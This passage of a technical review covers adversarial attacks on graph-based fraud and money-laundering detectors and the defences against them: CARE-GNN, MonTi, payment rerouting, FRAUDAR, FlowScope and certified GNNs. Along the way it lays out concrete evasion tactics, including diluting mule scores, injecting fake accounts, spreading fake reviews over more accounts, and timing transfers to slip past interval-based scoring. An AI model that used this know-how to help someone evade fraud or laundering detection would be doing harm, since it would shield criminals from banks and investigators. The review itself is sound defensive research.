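where $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, AGG combines their lists, $\oplus$ joins the result to $v$'s own list, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The network learns weights for these steps in training, and a final classifier turns the last list into a fraud score. After one round the score depends on direct neighbours, and after two it also depends on their neighbours.

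Suppose the only feature is the share of incoming money that an account passes on within a day. The network runs one round and scores each account by averaging its own value with its neighbours' average. A mule with a value of 0.9 deals only with three other mules, who also have 0.9, so its score is 0.9. It then makes small payments to nine ordinary customers with a value of 0.1. The neighbours' average falls to 0.3 and the mule's score to 0.6, although its own behaviour has hardly changed. With a cut-off of 0.7, the mule now evades detection. A ring that opened the nine accounts itself could also set their values to 0, which would lower the score to about 0.56.

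### Detectors that discount disguised neighbours

*Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of camouflage. Fraudsters can change their own features, for example by adding special characters to a fake review so that a text filter misses it, or they can connect to many honest accounts. The researchers looked for the second kind in 45,954 Yelp reviews, 14.5% of them spam. They linked reviews that had the same author, the same product and star rating, or the same product and month. About 90% of a spam review's neighbours were also spam when the link was a shared author, compared with 5% for the other two kinds of link.

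A spam review of a popular restaurant has mostly honest neighbours because the researchers linked it to every review of that restaurant with the same rating. Spammers don't really choose these links, though Dou and colleagues take the 5% as a sign of successful camouflage. The effect on a GNN is the same either way, since the honest neighbours outweigh the spam.

Their detector, CARE-GNN, is designed to filter out such neighbours. It trains a small classifier to estimate how likely an account is to be fraudulent from the account's own features, and measures the distance between two neighbours as the difference between their estimates. It then averages only the closest neighbours. A simple reinforcement learning rule adjusts the share of neighbours to keep, separately for each kind of link, until that share settles. In the example above, keeping the closest quarter of the 12 neighbours would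 leave only the three mules and restore the score to 0.9.

On the Yelp reviews, CARE-GNN had an area under the ROC curve of 0.757, compared with 0.621 for the best earlier detector and little better than chance for ordinary GNNs. On a set of Amazon reviewers it scored 0.897, but the small classifier did about as well as the whole network, so the graph added little. Two accounts can have the same estimated probability but quite different features, so a ring might design fake accounts that pass CARE-GNN's filter and still change the average.

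Another problem is that fraud is rare. In *Pick and Choose*, Liu, Ao and colleagues (2021) give the example of a fraudster with six neighbours, only one of them fraudulent, where messages from the other five easily obscure the fraudulent neighbour's message. They add that fraudsters may avoid trading with one another, which deprives a detector of useful links. Their detector, PC-GNN, picks fraudulent accounts for training more often than honest ones and drops dissimilar neighbours, much as CARE-GNN does. It also adds links between known frauds that look alike but have never dealt with each other. This last step needs labels, so it can affect training but can't add links for a new account of unknown status.

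PC-GNN is no longer the strongest detector on every dataset. *Mitigating Message Imbalance in Fraud Detection with Dual-View Graph Representation Learning* (2025) reports a ROC area of 0.809 for PC-GNN and 0.905 for the newer ConsisGAD on the Yelp reviews, though PC-GNN was slightly ahead on the Amazon data.

*Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduces GAGA, a detector that keeps every neighbour. It computes separate averages for known frauds, known honest accounts and unlabelled accounts. It does the same for neighbours two or more links away, and a transformer then learns how much weight to give each average. If the three mules in the example were already known frauds, the nine new contacts could not dilute their average, because unlabelled fake accounts fall into the third group. This protection weakens when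 an account has almost no labelled neighbours, because most of its neighbours are then in the unlabelled group and GAGA works much like an ordinary GNN.

### Fake accounts that hide a gang

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) was the first paper to attack these detectors with a generator trained against a GNN. The generator, MonTi, carries out a graph injection attack, adding fake nodes to the graph so that the detector misses the nodes of an existing gang. This is more realistic than altering other people's accounts or links, since anyone can register new accounts.

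MonTi is a black-box attack. The attacker can see the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, so MonTi trains against a surrogate GNN. For each fraud gang, it selects up to 128 nearby existing nodes as candidates for new links. A transformer takes the gang, these candidates and a set of blank fake nodes as input together, and outputs the features of every fake node and a score for every possible new link. Each fake node gets at least one link to a gang member. The rest of the link budget goes to the highest-scoring remaining links, so one fake node may have dozens of links and another only one. Most earlier methods added fake nodes one at a time and gave each the same number of links.

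The generator minimises the average over the gang's nodes $t$ of

$$\max(s_{t,1}-s_{t,0},\,0)$$

where $s_{t,1}$ is the surrogate's score for "fraud" and $s_{t,0}$ its score for "honest". A node stops counting once it looks more honest than fraudulent, which directs training towards the nodes that the surrogate still catches. There is no discriminator, so MonTi isn't a GAN, and its loss contains no realism term. The only limits are the budgets for nodes and links and simple bounds on the features, such as the highest and lowest values in the real data.

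Choi and colleagues tested MonTi on fake news articles linked by the people who tweeted them, on the Yelp reviews, and on claims from an anonymous medical insurer. The table shows the share of the gangs' fraudulent items that each detector missed before and after the attack. The surrogate was a plain GNN with no defence against camouflage.

| Detector | Fake news | Reviews | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
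| CARE-GNN | 48.0% → 88.4% | 29.8% → 55.6% | 16.4% → 18.6% |
| PC-GNN | 55.6% → 89.4% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 16.2% → 19.8% |
| GAGA | 21.7% → 41.3% | 28.0% → 29.6% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

The most dramatic results come from detectors that already performed badly. Before the attack, CARE-GNN missed almost half of the fake news and misclassified about 19% of the other test articles, and the attack made it nearly useless. GAGA started with far fewer errors, and the attack roughly doubled its misses on the news data. Part of the weakness on the reviews may come from the test itself. Choi and colleagues merged all kinds of link into one, so CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, which were designed to treat shared authors differently from shared star ratings, could not do so. The misses also depend on a fixed cut-off, and the study doesn't report whether a different one would have reduced them.

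The fake news attack was also large. For an average gang of about 12 articles, MonTi added an average of 52 fake ones with about 2,360 links. On the insurance data, it added 19 fake claims and 130 links for a gang of five or six. At the fake news ratio, a money mule ring would need more than four new accounts for each one it wanted to hide. The number of cases the detector missed rose sharply with the first additions and then levelled off, so a smaller attack might have much of the same effect.

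Much of the damage on the news data persisted when either the fake articles' features or their links were random. When Choi and colleagues replaced the generated features with those of randomly chosen real articles and used MonTi only to choose the links, CARE-GNN still missed 78% of the gangs' articles. With generated features and random links, it missed 80%. They didn't report a test with both random, which would show how much of the effect comes from just giving the gang new neighbours.

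Larger gangs benefited most. Choi and colleagues measured size by counting a gang's articles together with their direct neighbours.

| Gang and neighbours | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 48.0% → 58.7% | 54.5% → 61.6% | 16.4% → 28.0% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 51.3% → 83.4% | 58.4% → 86.4% | 11.6% → 28.0% |
| Over 1,000 | 55.0% → 98.7% | 61.4% → 98.2% | 28.7% → 56.1% |

The study's conclusion that large gangs are a particular threat is plausible, but the experiment gave those gangs more fake nodes. The budget for fake nodes was 5% of the size in the first column, with a minimum of one and a cap at the average. By that formula, each of the smallest gangs got one fake article and each of the largest got at least 50. The table therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of resources, although real gangs with more members probably have more resources.

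Choi and colleagues suggest several reasons why the attack was less effective on the insurance data. The gangs were smaller and the graph much sparser, which left fewer ways to connect fake claims. The features were also discrete, so the generator had less freedom to make up a claim. This is mildly encouraging for banks, because payment records also contain many categories. GAGA was the only one of the three detectors whose misses rose more on the insurance claims than on the reviews. This may be because only 10% of the claims had labels for training, compared with 40% of the reviews and articles, so fewer neighbours would have fallen into its labelled groups.

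Attacks weren't always stronger when the attacker trained on the same type of detector as the target. On the reviews, MonTi made CARE-GNN miss 32% of the fraud when the surrogate was another CARE-GNN, and 56% when it was a plain GNN. CARE-GNN's filtering may have given the generator a poor signal to learn from.

MonTi needs access to the whole graph, which is feasible for public reviews and tweets but not for payments, since only the bank has the full record. But a bank attacked this way might not notice that it was detecting less fraud, because the attack hardly changed the error rate on nodes outside the gangs.

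### Fake nodes that have to look real

The MonTi experiment has no second detector to find the fake nodes themselves. *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) tested such detectors against G-NIA, an earlier attack that Choi and colleagues also used for comparison, on a network of products that Amazon customers buy together. Five standard anomaly detectors found 98% of G-NIA's fake nodes on average. Removing these nodes reduced the share of targets that the GNN misclassified from about 99% to 20%. Adding a rule that fake nodes should resemble their neighbours reduced detection only to 91%.

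Tao and colleagues therefore built CANA, a framework that adds a GAN-style discriminator to an existing attack, which acts as the generator. The discriminator sees a node together with everything up to two links away and learns to tell the surroundings of fake nodes from those of real ones. The attack has to fool both the GNN and the discriminator, much as GANfather's generator has to avoid alerts and look real. Tao and colleagues report that attacks with CANA did considerably better when the defender also used anomaly detectors. They tested it on general-purpose graphs with no fraud labels.

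Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) added fake papers to two citation networks in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*. Their Greedy-GAN attack adds or removes one feature and one link at a time, choosing the changes that most increase a combined objective for fooling the GNN and a discriminator. On one network, the GNN's accuracy on 100 target papers fell from 84% to 8% without the discriminator and to 5% with it. The discriminator also made the fake papers harder to detect, lowering a separate classifier's F1 score from 0.73 to 0.35.

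When the researchers increased the weight on realism, the attack stayed about as effective until the weight was very large, and even at the largest value the GNN classified only a third of the target papers correctly. Realism therefore weakened this attack much less than it did the trading attack, where the disguised spoofer lost its entire gain. But the discriminator here saw only the features of each paper, so it could not detect strange links. The classifier that judged the fakes had also been trained only on random ones, which makes it a weak test. Fake citations also don't have to make money, whereas a spoofed order has to move the price.

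Attackers can use clustering too. In *Cluster Attack*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2021) work out which fake neighbour would do the most harm to each target, group targets with similar weaknesses by k-means, and give each group one fake node. Fake nodes never link to each other, because such links would make them easier to find. The method has no discriminator. It needs only part of the graph and a limited number of queries, but each query has to return the detector's score, which a bank wouldn't reveal.

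### Rerouting payments in a network with repeated transfers

Payment networks differ from these examples because the same two accounts often pay each other many times. In the laundering datasets that *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi et al., 2026) used, more than 91% of transactions were between pairs of accounts with several payments in the same direction. Earlier attacks on GNNs stored the graph as a table with one cell for each pair of accounts, so they couldn't change one payment without changing the others between the same two accounts.

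Heijmans and colleagues instead gave each payment its own column, with $-1$ in the sender's row and $+1$ in the receiver's. The attacker reroutes payments to new receivers but leaves senders, amounts and times unchanged. Rerouting is a discrete change, so it has no gradient, as with alert rules and clusters. The researchers therefore let each payment go partly to several accounts during the search. If $p$ is the probability of rerouting a payment and $q_i$ the probability that account $i$ is the new receiver, the original receiver's entry becomes $1-p$ and account $i$'s becomes $p\,q_i$. The attack adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent while keeping the expected number of rerouted payments within a budget. It then samples several complete sets of rerouted payments and keeps the one that damages the detector most. This white-box attack uses neither a generator network nor a GAN.

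The attacker also has to avoid leaving obvious traces. Instead of a discriminator, the researchers added a plausibility term to the attack's loss, so that it minimises $L_{\text{attack}}+\lambda L_{\text{cycle}}$, where

$$L_{\text{cycle}}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{c=2}^{3}\left(\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(A^c)-\mathrm{Tr}(A'^c)}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of accounts, and the matrices $A$ and $A'$ record which accounts have paid which before and after the attack. The diagonal of $A^3$ counts the three-step routes from each account back to itself. Its sum, the trace (Tr), counts every triangle three times, once from each corner, so the formula divides by 3. The formula counts pairs that pay each other in the same way, using $A^2$ and dividing by 2. The term is large if the attack creates or destroys many short cycles, which a bank might be counting. It leaves out cycles of more than three steps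 because a longer route can visit an account twice, in which case it is not a true cycle.

With $\lambda=0.05$, this kind of disguise kept the short-cycle counts much closer to their original values and raised the detector's PR-AUC under attack by less than one percentage point. Larger weights mostly just weakened the attack. But the term preserves only two statistics, so a bank that monitored something else, such as how often accounts pay someone new, might still notice the change.

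The researchers first tested the attack on artificial networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments, where a GNN had to recognise 11 patterns such as fan-ins and cycles. Rerouting 10% of the payments cut the average PR-AUC from 99% to 80%. Detection of cycles with five or six accounts dropped from near-perfect to below 60%, perhaps partly because a long cycle breaks if any one of its payments goes elsewhere. Detection of scatter-gather patterns, in which money spreads out and comes together again, fell much less.

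This also makes the result harder to interpret. The attack's objective uses the labels from before the rerouting. If the evaluation does too, accounts that are no longer on a six-account cycle are still labeled as being on one, and the detector would be right not to flag some of the accounts it is counted as missing.

The second test avoids this problem. It uses AMLWorld, IBM's simulated laundering dataset from the earlier experiments, in two versions with different shares of laundering. The attacker can reroute only illicit payments, and only to accounts that take part in laundering somewhere in the data, so a rerouted payment remains illicit. In the version with more laundering, the test period had 1,611 illicit payments and 6,357 accounts that could receive them.

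| Illicit payments rerouted | Fall in PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | under 5% |
| 50% | up to one fifth |

Random rerouting of the same number of payments did much less damage. Half of the illicit payments is only about 0.1% of all payments in that test period, so a small, well-placed change to the network can do harm. But a launderer would have to reorganise much of the operation to gain much. A different GNN, Multi-PNA, lost only about 3% on the version with more laundering and about 24% on the other version, so the damage varies a lot by detector and dataset.

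The attacker in this test is stronger than a real launderer in that it can use every criminal account in the data, as if all the gangs shared their mules. But it changes only the payments it reroutes. If a mule no longer receives 5,000 dollars, its onward payment still takes place, possibly with money it doesn't have. A real ring would also have to change the later payments, which could make the disguise harder or give the detector less to find.

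When the attacker could reroute anyone's payments to any account, changing 10% of payments cut PR-AUC by 39–70%. Random rerouting alone cut it by 19–64%, and criminals don't control honest customers' payments, so these figures mainly show how much the detector depends on an intact network.

### Training the detector against the attack

Adversarial training prepares a detector for such changes by attacking it while it learns. For a detector $f$ with parameters $\theta$, a graph $G$ and correct labels $y$, the aim is

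$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\tilde G\in B(G,\Delta)}\;L\big(f_\theta(\tilde G),\,y\big)$$

where $B(G,\Delta)$ contains every graph that the attacker can make from $G$ by rerouting at most $\Delta$ payments. The inner part finds the altered graph on which the detector makes the most errors, and the outer part changes the detector to make fewer errors on that graph. Both parts pull against each other, as in a GAN, but the opponent here is a search through altered graphs rather than a second network. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly, so Heijmans and colleagues run a shortened version of their attack during training, and attack the finished detector again with the full version. That is a better test than giving a retrained detector the old attacks, which Hu and Tan's malware detector passed easily until they retrained the attacker.

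On the artificial networks, the retrained detectors kept a PR-AUC of about 88% when the attack rerouted 10% of the payments, compared with 80% for the undefended detector. Without an attack, their PR-AUC stayed close to 99%. Training against an attack that rerouted only 0.5% of payments gave most of the benefit, but even the best detector recovered less than half of the PR-AUC lost to the attack. The results were similar when the researchers left out the plausibility term, so the defence didn't depend on the attacker preserving short cycles.

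On the IBM data, the defence worked better. The researchers continued training the detector while the attack rerouted 20% of the illicit payments. Even when the final attack rerouted 50%, the detector lost only about as much performance as the undefended one lost to random rerouting. A detector trained against 10% rerouting was less robust, and its losses kept growing when the attacker rerouted more than that.

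The defence probably worked because the attacker couldn't change senders, amounts or times, so the detector could learn to rely on them more and on the choice of receiver less. Paladini and colleagues' defence for online banking similarly kept the details a thief can't imitate as evidence of fraud. Retraining against an attacker who could reroute any payment, which no criminal could do, also made the detectors more robust, but it lowered their PR-AUC without an attack by 2.0 to 6.5 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, the retrained detectors were worse than the ordinary detector until the attacker rerouted more than 2% of all payments.

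The same reasoning suggests that the defence might fail if a launderer who can't profitably reroute payments instead changes the amounts or timing, opens new accounts as MonTi does, or adds intermediaries. Heijmans and colleagues trained and tested against one kind of change, and warn that a detector hardened against rerouting may remain vulnerable to altered payment details. Clark's experiment on the same family of data suggests that this matters, since even random changes that added accounts to the laundering made a detector miss much more of it, and training only against rerouting includes no examples of schemes with extra accounts. Chen and colleagues' retrained malware classifier had the same limitation with kinds of noise that weren't in its training data.

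Real launderers know far less than this white-box attacker, so the measured losses probably overstate the damage they could do with this kind of change. But the defence may not hold against other attacks. This attack follows the detector's gradient, and retraining may make that gradient less useful without making the detector much harder to fool by other means. MonTi's results on the reviews, where a plain surrogate produced a stronger attack than a copy of the target, show that this can happen. A simple check would be to attack the retrained detector with payments rerouted to fool an ordinary one.

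The evidence on the IBM data is also thin. The researchers repeated each attack three times but trained only one detector of each kind per dataset, so the spread in their results reflects variation between attacks, not between detectors. Another training run could give a noticeably different detector, and the changes in PR-AUC without an attack, at most 1.3 percentage points, could easily be chance. The study also doesn't report recall at a fixed number of investigated payments, with and without the attack, which a bank with limited capacity to investigate would want to know.

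## Detectors designed so that disguise does not lower the score

Adversarial training helps a detector resist the kinds of change its designers anticipated. Another approach is to choose a score that a whole class of changes can't lower, so the designers don't have to guess which of those changes a fraudster will try.

### Counting only the links inside a group

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed such a score for fake reviews and fake followers. Their graph links accounts to targets, such as the products they review or the people they follow. A ring sells links to paying customers and disguises its accounts by linking them to honest targets as well. For a group $S$ of accounts and targets, the score is

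$$g(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\text{ inside }S}\frac{1}{\log(d_j+5)}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of members and $d_j$ is the number of links that target $j$ receives from anybody. A link to somebody with a million followers counts less than a third as much as a link to somebody with 50, because honest accounts also crowd around popular targets.

The search for the highest-scoring group starts with every account and target in the graph. It removes the member that contributes least to the total, updates the contributions of that member's neighbours, and repeats this until none are left. It then returns the highest-scoring group found along the way.

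This shortcut finds a group with at least half the highest possible score, $g$. Every member of the best group contributes at least $g$, since removing a weaker member would raise the average. When the search first removes one of these members, everybody still present contributes at least $g$. Each link counts towards two members, so the score at that moment is at least $g/2$.

Links to honest targets can't lower the ring's score. For example, if $S$ contains the ring's accounts and their customers, the score of $S$ doesn't fall when one of the accounts follows a celebrity outside $S$.

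1. The new link has one end outside the group, so it does not enter the sum.
2. The group has as many members as before.
3. The weight of each inside link depends only on how many links its target receives. The inside targets are the customers, and the new link goes to somebody else.

The score therefore stays the same no matter how many such links the ring adds. The argument also covers hijacked accounts, whose honest history already disguises them. The argument would fail if the weights depended on how many links an account sends, because each extra link would make the fake links count for less.

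When the six accounts added 30 outside links, their conductance, a clustering measure, rose from 0 to 0.5, but with equal weights their score stayed at 2.5 (15 internal links divided by 6 accounts). With FRAUDAR's weights, the score stays the same only if the accounts sent the 30 new links and $d_j$ counts only links received. If $d_j$ counted all of an account's links, it would rise from 5 to 10 for each member, and the score would fall by 15%.

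### How much fraud can stay hidden

Because the search finds at least half the best score, no group anywhere in the graph can score more than twice as much as the group it returns, $\hat S$. Hooi and colleagues turn this into a limit on a ring with $m$ accounts and $n$ customers, which can have at most

$$2(m+n)\,g(\hat S)\,\log(m/\lambda+5)$$

fake links. Here $\lambda$ is the smallest share of any customer's links that are fake. On reviews from TripAdvisor, with $\lambda$ at one half, a ring of 50 accounts serving 100 to 1,000 products had to stay below 2% of all possible links. That is less than one fake review per product on average. If only a twentieth of a customer's links were fake, the limit would be about 50% higher.

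The theorem limits how large a ring can be, but it doesn't guarantee that the returned group is the ring. If honest people form a very dense group, the search may return that group instead, and the limit becomes looser. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unlikely to find a ring much sparser than the densest honest group.

The FRAUDAR paper tested its detector by adding a ring of 200 fake accounts, and 200 products for them to promote, to part of Amazon's review graph. The ring either had no disguise, added links to random products, added links to popular products, or used hijacked accounts. Once the ring had at least 4% of the possible links between its accounts and the products they promoted, FRAUDAR's F1 score was above 0.95 in all four cases. SpokEn, an older method based on eigenvectors, reached 0.9 only when the ring was undisguised and had more than 6% of those links.

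### Chains, lopsided groups and larger rings

The guarantee covers only extra links to honest targets, and a ring can change its shape in other ways. A laundering chain of ten accounts has nine links, so with equal weights it scores 0.9, and longer chains always score below 1. With the same weights, the six accounts score 2.5 even if they exchange small sums while the chain moves millions.

Lopsided groups also get low scores. If 1,000 accounts all follow the same three customers, every possible link exists, but the score is only $3{,}000/1{,}003$, or about 3. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) found this weakness in experiments, although FRAUDAR resisted camouflage in the same tests.

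A ring can also spread its work over more accounts to lower the score, as *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) points out. Suppose ten products each need 1,000 fake reviews. If 1,000 accounts review all ten, the score is 9.9. If 5,000 accounts review two each, the score falls to 2.0, but the ring needs 4,000 more accounts. The paper's detector, FraudTrap, looks for groups of similar targets instead of dense blocks of accounts and targets.

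### Scoring the money that passes through

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *FlowScope*, designed a score for layering. It looks for source accounts that send money through middle accounts at the bank to destination accounts. For each middle account $i$, let $f_i$ be the smaller and $q_i$ the larger of two amounts: the money it receives from the group and the money it passes on within the group. The score is

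$$g(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i\big(f_i-\lambda(q_i-f_i)\big)$$

where $\lambda$, which was 4 in the tests, is now the penalty for money left behind. A mule who receives 10,000 dollars and passes on 9,000 adds $9{,}000-4\times1{,}000=5{,}000$ to the total. One who passes on less than 8,000 lowers it. GANfather's generator has a similar goal, so FlowScope comes close to using the launderer's aim as the detector.

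A mule's wages and grocery payments don't affect the score, because they come from and go to people outside the group. Sending some of the stolen money to outsiders lowers the score, but the ring then has to give up that money or collect it by another route. Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much money each account can launder undetected, but the limit rises quickly as the ring leaves more money behind. The main factor in the limit is 1.7 times as high for a ring that leaves 10 dollars for every 100 it passes on as for one that leaves nothing. At 20 dollars it is five times as high, and at 25 there is no limit.

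The researchers tested FlowScope on a week of transfers at an anonymous bank with millions of accounts, and on six years of data from a much smaller Czech bank. They added artificial laundering through seven source, five middle and three destination accounts. At the large bank, FlowScope reached an F1 score of 0.9 once the ring moved $76 million, compared with $122 million for SpokEn and $180 million for FRAUDAR. At the Czech bank, FlowScope reached that score at $240,000 and SpokEn at $1.46 million, while FRAUDAR never reached it. FlowScope was clearly better at finding flows, but at the large bank the ring had to move about $5 million per account, so a gang passing on the money from one false invoice would be far too small to stand out.

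Spreading a fixed total over more accounts still worked as a disguise against FlowScope, though less well than against FRAUDAR. At the large bank, FlowScope kept an F1 score of 0.9 for rings of up to 90 accounts, while FRAUDAR did so for rings of up to 33.

*CubeFlow* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added time to the score by treating each middle account separately in each interval, which was 20 minutes at the large bank and three days at the Czech one. Money that arrives in one interval and leaves in another counts as left behind in the account. Mules can therefore avoid detection by holding the money until a later interval, but the bank may freeze the account in the meantime.

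CubeFlow scored 0.94 to 0.97 on artificial laundering in the Czech data, compared with at most 0.73 for the other detectors. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the ring while it is still moving little money. But the researchers did not compare CubeFlow with FlowScope, which had scored 0.94 to 0.97 in a similar test on the same data. Their artificial mules also received and sent all their money within one interval, which is the behaviour CubeFlow looks for. So it is unclear how much taking time into account helps.

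Both methods also found a real laundering group at the large bank. It seems to be the same group in both studies, with 4 source, 12 middle and 2 destination accounts, so the evidence from real laundering comes from a single case.

### Training against a mixture of spammers

*Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning* (Dou, Ma and colleagues, 2020) presents Nash-Detect, which combines five existing detectors, including FRAUDAR, to resist five hand-written methods of posting fake Yelp reviews. Four of these methods use established accounts (those with more than ten reviews), and the fifth uses a new account for each review.

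The system measures how much the missed reviews would raise a business's revenue. It takes the formula from marketing research, which found that established ("elite") reviewers have more influence. If $p$ is the spammer's mixture of strategies and $q$ the weights on the detectors, training looks for

$$\min_q\max_p\sum_v\max\{0,\,E_v(p,q)\}$$

where $E_v$ is the gain to business $v$. In each of 50 rounds, the simulated spammer picks a strategy for every business and posts reviews, and the combined detector removes the 1% of reviews it finds most suspicious. Strategies that raised revenue get more weight, and so do detectors that would have caught the most damaging missed reviews. The objective has the same form as a GAN's, but the spammer can only mix fixed strategies, so this is not a GAN.

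The table shows the spammer's gain on Yelp's Chicago reviews, in the researchers' units, when each detector worked alone.

| Spamming strategy | Against FRAUDAR | Against the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Established accounts that look least suspicious from their links and behaviour | 1.42 | 4.89–4.91 |
| Established accounts with the least dense surroundings | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |
| Established accounts with the least suspicious behaviour | 3.07 | 4.90–4.91 |
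| Random established accounts | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |
| A new account for each review | 0.58 | 0.53–0.59 |

FRAUDAR was the only detector that reduced the gain much, and only for two strategies. A spammer who chose accounts to keep the density low evaded it completely. Recall can also mislead. Most detectors could catch 80% of the fake reviews and hardly reduce the gain, because they caught the new accounts and missed the established ones.

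In tests with new sets of accounts, Nash-Detect left spammers with a smaller gain than any single detector did on two of the three datasets. On the third, FRAUDAR alone did better, because more of the test accounts had over 100 reviews and formed dense blocks that were easy to find. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that a spammer might use a strategy outside the five. The simulated spammers posted no reviews of other businesses as camouflage, so the experiment doesn't test FRAUDAR's main strength.

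### Guarantees for graph neural networks

Recent GNN detectors are still mostly designed to filter out disguise. *SCFCRC* (2025) filters both imitated features and links to honest users, and *Grad* (2025) uses a diffusion model to add helpful links to the graph. *Grad* also reports that organised fraudsters now adapt their disguise to a platform's detector. Their similarity to honest users was 83.2%, compared with 41.8% for fraudsters in the common Amazon benchmark, which may therefore be too easy.

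Such defences lack proofs, and stronger attacks often break them. A certified defence proves that a prediction will stay the same whatever an attacker does within a budget, such as 20 added links. *Exact verification* checks this for an existing detector. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) translates a trained GNN into constraints and uses a solver to check whether any permitted change alters the prediction.

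On fraud data from Amazon and Yelp, a small attack budget was enough in most cases. GNNs that average messages from neighbouring nodes were the most vulnerable. On the Amazon data, changing only the username length, to a value from 1 to 10, altered 29.1% of predictions. That figure includes changes in both directions, so it isn't the share of fraudsters who could hide this way.

Randomised smoothing builds a detector that is easier to certify. It makes thousands of noisy copies of the graph by adding and deleting links at random, classifies the account in each copy, and takes a majority vote. A few links added by an attacker are hard to distinguish from the noise, so they can't change the outcome if the majority is large enough. The guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty, because it relies on a sample of noisy graphs.

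The noise also destroys useful information, and on one citation network it cut accuracy to 14.7%. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first repairs each noisy graph using the nodes' features, then ignores low-confidence votes. With these steps, the share of predictions that were both correct and certified against 20 added links rose to 72.6%.

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) splits the graph into parts and lets the GNN vote once on each. Every link belongs to only one part, so changing a link changes at most one vote. Suppose 450 of 500 parts vote "fraud" and 50 vote "honest". After 199 changed votes the result is still 251 to 249, so 199 changed links cannot change the prediction. A second way of splitting the graph puts all of a fake account's outgoing links in one part, so the account changes at most one vote however many links it has. This would address attacks like MonTi's. AuditVotes'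 guarantee does not cover those attacks, because it applies to changed links between existing accounts.

| Method | Data | Changes covered | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditVotes | T-Finance, real transactions | 30 added links | 86.8% |
| AuditVotes | AMLSim, simulated laundering | 30 added links | 74.2% |
| AGNNCert | general test graphs | 200 links or accounts | about 70% |

These budgets are large compared with most accounts' number of contacts, but the guarantee may partly come from ignoring the graph, since a classifier that doesn't use links is unaffected by changes to them. In the example with 500 parts, an account with ten links has no links in at least 490 of them, so the votes from those parts depend only on the account's own features.

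The results on transactions also count all accounts, not just fraudulent ones. A detector that labeled every account honest would have a perfect certificate and almost perfect accuracy, because mules are rare. Lai and colleagues don't report what share of the launderers their certified detector catches.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives a related guarantee against poisoning. It trains a classifier on each part of the training graph and combines their predictions by vote. The winning label stays the same under any number of changes up to about half its lead in votes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends this line of work to attacks that combine false labels with altered links.

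### What each defence costs the attacker and the investigator

| Defence | What evasion costs | Evidence on false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| FRAUDAR | more accounts, or fewer fake links | about half of a sample of flagged accounts showed no clear sign of fraud |
| FlowScope | more accounts, or money left behind | no rate for everyday use |
| CubeFlow | the same, or slower transfers | no rate for everyday use |
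| Nash-Detect | established accounts that don't form dense blocks | assumes that people check the top 1% of reviews without error |
| AuditVotes | more added links than the budget | 13% and 25% of accounts misclassified without an attack |

In a 2009 graph of 41.7 million Twitter users, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of all possible links present. Hooi and colleagues had people label 125 accounts from each side without knowing which accounts the algorithm had flagged. Of these, 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts were labelled fraudulent or had been deleted or suspended. The rate was 25% among unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers and 12% among random accounts. The block was therefore suspicious, but suspending everyone in it might have punished many honest users.

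Retuned clustering settings also force attackers to give up shared lookups if they want to disguise themselves. CoinJoin-aware clustering mainly protects investigators from false merges. Adversarial training can work against a wider range of changes than FRAUDAR's proof covers, but it raised false alarms in the online banking tests.

The certified detectors would currently give a bank the most false alerts. If a detector misclassified 13% of 100,000 accounts and only 100 of those accounts belonged to mules, it would flag at least 12,900 honest customers.

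## How closely the experiments match real financial crime

Whether any of these defences would protect a bank depends on how closely the test data resemble its own records. Banks rarely release those records, so most researchers use simulated transactions, statistical imitations of real ones, or Bitcoin's public ledger. Real data have labels only for criminals who have already been identified, and simulated data contain only the kinds of laundering their designers thought of, so neither is likely to include many labelled examples of launderers who evaded a real detector.

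### Where the data and the labels come from

The laundering data that Clark and Heijmans and colleagues used in their attacks came from AMLWorld, a simulator built at IBM. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes its virtual economy, in which people and companies pay salaries, buy supplies and hold accounts at several banks. Some of them earn money from one of nine crimes, such as smuggling or extortion, and launder it. The simulator tracks this money and labels every payment made with it as laundering. If a smuggler pays somebody 100 dollars and that person passes on 50, both payments get the label. Depending on the version, one transaction in 807 or one in 1,750 is laundering.

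Altman and colleagues argue that simulated data can be even better than real data for comparing detectors, because most real laundering goes undetected and so has no label. But the simulated labels are complete only for the laundering that the simulator can produce. The researchers also found that about one simulated transaction in 21,000 belonged to one of two laundering patterns, the same rate as in a study of a large Italian bank. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the Italian study counted 855 patterns, not transactions. The comparison therefore assumes about ten transactions per pattern, and the study may have missed some patterns.

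Scores may not carry over even between versions of the same simulation. Detectors trained on data with more laundering found almost nothing in the smallest of the datasets with less laundering, but on the medium-sized one they outperformed detectors trained on that dataset.

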